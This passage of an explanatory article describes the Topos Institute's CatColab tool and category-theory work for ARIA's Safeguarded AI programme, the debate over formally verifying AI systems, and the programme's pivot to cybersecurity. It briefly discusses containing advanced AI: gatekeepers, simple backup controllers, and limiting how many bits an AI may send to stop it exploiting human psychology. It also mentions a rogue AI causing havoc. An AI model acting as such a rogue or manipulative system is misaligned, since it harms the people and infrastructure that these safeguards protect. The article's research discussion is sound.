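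Other objections concern the specification. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead out of context, so it is unclear what a proof that a chatbot never misinforms would have to show. Ammann agrees that chatbots are a poor fit. On a power grid, engineers can list many of the states to avoid, such as an overloaded line. They can also simplify the task by requiring only that the advanced controller keep the system in states from which a simple backup could bring it to safety. Fong's second step, negotiation, matters most for questions that engineering does not settle, such as which districts should lose power first in a shortage. In his thesis, Dalrymple likewise set aside money for social scientists to work out how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.

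The dispute over dangerous DNA shows how much a specification's wording matters. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people requires simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Ammann would ask only whether any protein of the virus could help it enter a human cell, and accepts that this test would also ban some useful gene therapies. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proofs about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, would have a safety board list the permitted sequences and prove only that the machine makes nothing else. His version is the easiest to build, but it relies on the board to judge the biology.

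People may be harder to model than cells. One commenter asked Ammann how anyone could write a sound model of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI from exploiting it. Another suggested limiting how many bits the AI may send to people, but admitted that nobody knows what limit would be safe. Ammann restricts the approach to cases where individual choices average out. Household demand for electricity averages out reasonably well, but the choices of attackers do not, and Fong's list of threats to the grid includes cyber and physical attacks. The modeller can treat an attacker like the chess opponent and allow for every possible move, but someone has to identify those moves first. Reactions also don't average out when everyone responds to the same forecast, as in the pandemic that inspired the 2022 post.

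Dickson doubts that AI will remove these difficulties in time. In 2024 he granted that AI would help with proofs, and it has since become very good at them. But he thought writing the models and specifications was the harder part, and that an AI able to do it would already be dangerous. Ammann expects modelling assistants to develop much as programming assistants did, with people auditing every model. This would weaken Dickson's objection if the models stay small and clear enough to audit.

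Formal models may not be the only way to make AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of general AI systems, and he expects developers who rely on it alone to lose to their competitors. Ammann presents the approach as one part of a portfolio. Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible and the dangers of advanced AI to show that it is important, though different people often make the two arguments. The complaint fits Dalrymple's thesis, which moves from power grids to rogue AI. Ammann answers that verified infrastructure would leave a rogue AI fewer ways to cause havoc. The complaint applies less to Fong, who argues only that the method would help people decide whether to deploy an AI in a system like the grid.

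Engineers could also let an AI learn its own model of the world from data. Zou (2026), a research fellow at the University of York, argues in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that learned models predict well but usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits on which a safety case depends. For example, such a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but safety engineers need to know how the risk changes as visibility gets worse, and when a vehicle has left the conditions under which they validated it. Zou's argument supports Fong's third step, the need for a model that people can read and check. But Zou proposes using structural causal models, so one can accept that step without accepting that category theory is the way to build the model.

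## What has Topos built for the Safeguarded AI programme, and is it used?

Topos contributes a theory project and a piece of software to Safeguarded AI. The theory project, David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK's "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI", is one of 22 on ARIA's list. The software is CatColab, an open-source web tool for building formal models collaboratively, whose team includes Evan Patterson, Tim Hosgood, Kevin Carlson and Fong. ARIA's list doesn't give funding amounts or dates for individual projects. For scale, Jade Master, who co-leads another of the theory projects, reports having received £279,000 from ARIA in *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, an appeal for further funding on Manifund.

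In August 2025, 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol, where Topos demonstrated CatColab. Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, reported that ARIA provides most of the funding for Topos's UK branch and that his own work on cospans helped inspire Myers's theory. He nevertheless decided to stay out of the programme. He prefers to avoid AI, and he thought the project might make AI better or do harm, so he was watching with "profoundly mixed emotions".

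Matteo Capucci, another theorist with ARIA funding, replied that category theory is too abstract for anyone to rule out harmful uses. He thought mathematicians should therefore promote good uses, such as balancing electricity grids. He wrote that much of the work combines existing methods, and that the novelty is mostly in combining them all at once.

### Building a model in CatColab

Topos and its collaborators had earlier written AlgebraicJulia, a family of modelling packages for the programming language Julia. According to Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024), most of these packages required users to learn a good deal of category theory as well as Julia. That kept the audience small and discouraged people who might have built simpler apps on top of them, so Topos decided to build one itself.

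A CatColab user starts a notebook and chooses a "logic", the tool's name for a modelling language. The first version, in October 2024, had five logics. The logic determines what a model can contain. For instance, a causal loop diagram has variables and arrows with plus or minus signs, while a stock-flow diagram has quantities and the flows between them. The user builds the model cell by cell and can add explanations in ordinary text. They then open an analysis in a panel beside the model.

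Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) gives a small example. A user first draws a general model of predators and prey with two arrows. The arrow from prey to predators has a plus sign because more prey means more predators. The arrow back has a minus sign because more predators means fewer prey. The user then starts a second model with variables for foxes, rabbits and grass, and imports the first model twice. In one copy, the rabbits are the predators and the grass is the prey, and in the other, the foxes are the predators and the rabbits are the prey.

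The two copies join at the rabbits, much as two of Fong's circuits join at a shared terminal. The combined diagram implies that more foxes means fewer rabbits, and so more grass, an effect that neither copy contains on its own. It has no numbers, so it gives the direction of this effect but not its size.

Other logics support more exact questions. A Petri net describes a process as tokens moving between places. A transition can fire when each of its input places holds a token, and firing moves tokens to its output places. Topos used a Petri net to model how a bacterium breaks glucose down into lactate. CatColab can simulate these nets with differential equations, or with random events that affect one individual at a time. It can also check whether a net can reach certain arrangements of tokens from a given starting arrangement. If one of those arrangements represents an accident, this is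 a simple safety check, and it is the closest these releases come to the programme's original aim.

In the January release, users could import one model into another only in the simplest logics. Version 0.5, in March, extended this feature to Petri nets. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), published on 1 June, added it for stock-flow diagrams, so every logic now has it. Users can also write their own polynomial differential equations and reuse them inside larger models. The demonstration defines sine and cosine by each other's rates of change and imports them into an invented scientific model. A new analysis also draws a diagram of which parts a model contains and which variables they share.

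CatColab can now call AlgebraicJulia, but only for a proof of concept that turns a diagram into a table. It cannot yet simulate many interacting individuals or quantities that vary across space, though both are planned. Topos Institute had announced no further release on its blog by 9 November 2026.

### Modelling with language models

Patterson published two posts called "Changing the frame" on the Topos blog in September and October 2026, about building formal models with the help of language models. An essay under the same title, Ink & Switch's *changing the frame*, sets out the argument. (Ink & Switch is the group behind Automerge, the software that CatColab uses to store shared documents.)

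A frame, in the essay's sense, is the set of concepts and rules in which someone writes a model. Spreadsheets have a loose frame, since anyone can type anything into any cell, while databases have a strict one that is hard to change. Most people prefer loose frames because a strict one may stop them from expressing what they need. Teams of programmers make up for the looseness with a shared understanding of how their code should work. A language model lacks that understanding and takes the easiest route to working code, so the code gradually becomes incoherent. People who only review the results get bored and miss mistakes. The essay's remedy is to make frames both stricter and much easier to change.

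It tries this on US government data about airline journeys. One table lists tickets, another lists "markets" (one direction of a trip), and a third lists "coupons" (single flights). Each coupon refers to a market and a ticket, and each market refers to a ticket. The user has a language model import the data under a loose frame, and a type checker, which is an ordinary program, reports any broken links.

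The user then adds a rule that going from a coupon to its market and then to the ticket must give the same ticket as going directly from the coupon. This is an equation between paths, like the textbook's rule about secretaries and departments. If the data satisfy it, the direct link is redundant, and the user can delete its column and let the software compute the link when needed. Language models were good at suggesting further rules, many of which held. Later the user asks the model to reorganise the frame by giving airports their own table.

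The language model can guess freely because the checker catches any rule that the data contradict. A rule that passes may still be a coincidence in one sample of flights, so someone who knows the airline business has to decide whether it is real. Past data would be even less conclusive for a power grid, because a model of the grid also has to cover actions that nobody has taken yet.

According to the essay, building a formal model forces people to clarify their ideas, and giving this up would weaken human capability. This is its response to some people's suggestion that humans could stop looking at formal models and talk to the AI in ordinary language instead. Fong's argument about the grid also depends on people understanding the model.

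### Two tanks and a theorem

Joining models does not by itself show that the whole is safe. *Call for applications* (Patterson, 2026), a November advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of a chemical plant whose tanks must never fill beyond a critical level.

In a simplified case, liquid flows only from tank 1 to tank 2. Tank 2 has a capacity of 100 litres and starts with 40. Whenever it contains more than 50 litres, a drain removes 3 litres a minute. If tank 1 sends at most 3 litres a minute, tank 2 never passes 50, because above that level the drain removes at least as much as comes in.

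Now suppose tank 1 avoids overflowing by releasing 5 litres a minute. Tank 2 reaches 50 litres after two minutes. From then on it gains 2 litres a minute, and it overflows 25 minutes later. The plant floods even though tank 1 is safe by itself and tank 2 is safe with the inflow its designer expected.

Assume-guarantee reasoning prevents this by stating what each part needs and what it promises:

- tank 2 assumes an inflow of at most 3 litres a minute, and guarantees a level of at most 50 litres;
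- tank 1 guarantees an outflow of at most 3 litres a minute.

Tank 1's guarantee meets tank 2's assumption, so tank 2 is safe in the combined plant. An engineer can later replace tank 1 with any other source that keeps to 3 litres a minute, without examining tank 2 again. A compositionality theorem establishes that this kind of inference is valid for a class of systems. Engineers then have to check only the parts and the connections, as with the vehicle in Fong and Spivak's textbook.

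The example in Patterson's own figure is harder. A pipe joins the two tanks, and the three components share variables for pressure and flow. Each tank now affects the other, because a fuller tank 2 pushes back against the flow from tank 1. Each tank might meet its guarantee only if the other does, so a proof has to rule out both failing together.

Topos hopes to obtain such theorems from the double-operadic theory of systems, which Sophie Libkind and Myers first described in 2025. The theory uses a double category, a structure with two kinds of arrow. One kind compares systems, for example by mapping a detailed model to a simpler one, and the other connects them. Topos plans to attach to each system all the specifications one could write for it, along with rules for carrying a specification from one system to another. Connecting two systems would then also combine what is known about their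 safety.

So far researchers have carried out this plan only for generalised Moore machines. A Moore machine has an internal state that changes with its input, and its output depends on the state alone. The simplified tanks have this one-way form. For such machines, the theory yields a version of assume-guarantee reasoning that builds on earlier work by Patrick Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou. Capucci and Myers followed in April 2026 with a paper on using the same kind of reasoning to combine Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity, like energy, that never increases as a system runs, and engineers use it to prove that the system is stable.

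The plan does not yet cover components that share variables, and the new postdoc's job is to extend it to them. CatColab joins models by sharing variables, so its users can already assemble models for which Topos has no general theorem about combining safety proofs.

### The change of course

The programme around these projects has changed a good deal. Dalrymple's plan combined mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the AI systems, but cancelled this strand in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general AI systems would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he would probably not have chosen any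 team.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, then took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She also gives up on timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, and aims instead to make society more resilient.

The thesis still proposes using category theory, on the grounds that electronic circuits, Petri nets and the internal representations of computer programs are all diagrams of objects related by rules, so a single mathematical language could describe them all. The programme's most ambitious aim is to do for uncertain knowledge what Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model did for databases. The suggested reading includes Fong and Spivak's textbook and CatColab.

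The applications changed more. On its programme page, ARIA announces eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million and says it will not hold a planned second funding round for physical systems controlled by software. Fong's power grid is one such system. Existing projects on these systems will continue to their scheduled end. The thesis still lists energy among the areas to tackle once the tools mature, but the programme finishes at the end of 2027.

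In ARIA's view, cybersecurity is more urgent because AI is making attackers more capable. It is also more tractable. In an earlier DARPA programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle was the work of writing the proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the system.

AI has removed much of that obstacle. Urban (2026) describes in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* how a language model wrote about 130,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics between 22 December and 4 January, on a subscription that cost about $100. A proof checker verifies such work, but it cannot check whether a theorem's formal statement matches what people need. Urban's project drew on a topology textbook, which states its theorems precisely, but no such textbook exists for a national grid. Ammann writes that as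 proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

This makes a tool for writing readable models more valuable than it was in 2024. It also means that the reasoning that ended the machine-learning strand could apply to CatColab. If general AI systems learn to write good models unaided, CatColab will be useful mainly for helping people check those models.

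### Who uses the tools?

Few people outside Topos's own circle used its earlier modelling software. The best-known example is StockFlow, which Baez and others developed with Nate Osgood, a computer scientist who models epidemics. Osgood had worked on Canada's response to the pandemic and found that existing software did not let experts combine knowledge from different fields. With StockFlow, one specialist can model the spread of a disease while another models how health disparities affect infection rates, and the team can then join the two models. The approach also keeps track of what each number stands for. Baez points out that conventional software does not, which makes it easy to confuse 35 dollars with 35 people or 35 doses of a drug.

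Wolchover found in March 2026 that StockFlow had not yet spread among epidemiologists, although Osgood teaches it to his students. The mathematician Tom Leinster called it "serious stuff" that could really be used, but he was describing its potential. Amar Hadzihasanovic, a theorist in the ARIA programme, said the field always faces the obstacle it met in climate modelling, which is that modellers would have to invest a great deal before seeing any benefit.

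Hadzihasanovic and Capucci expect the investment to pay off as systems grow more interconnected and AI runs more of them. Both have a stake in whether it does, and their prediction is about the long run. CatColab is a more immediate answer, because people can use it without first learning Julia or category theory. But Topos did not declare the tool ready for serious conversations with experts about what they want from software until January 2026, 15 months after the launch. By comparison, the start-up HASH, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains in the same programme, has interviewed more than 80 people in that industry.

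Master, who works within the programme, describes her project in an appeal for funding. Her line that the programme "fails to have a suitable world model engine" appears to describe what would happen if her project failed, not the programme's current state. She works on Petri nets with random behaviour, and reports that her team's method for checking them is already in use in a tool called Petrinaut. CatColab has experimental support for importing Petrinaut's nets. But the number of possible states grows very quickly as the nets get larger, and she has yet to work out the compositionality theorems that should control this growth. She expects the work to outlast the programme and has begun looking for other funders.

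In its *Topos Strategic Plan* for 2025 to 2028, Topos Institute promised that by mid-2026 one of its tools would have a hundred people using it at least once a week as an essential part of their work. The announcement of version 0.6, published just as this deadline arrived, gives no user numbers, so it is unclear whether Topos met the target. Other signs of interest are slight. Osgood wrote about building models in CatColab for the Topos blog in July 2025. The developers of another modelling platform write in *visualizing a platform for live world models* that they draw "considerable inspiration" from Topos's methods, though they are building their own software.
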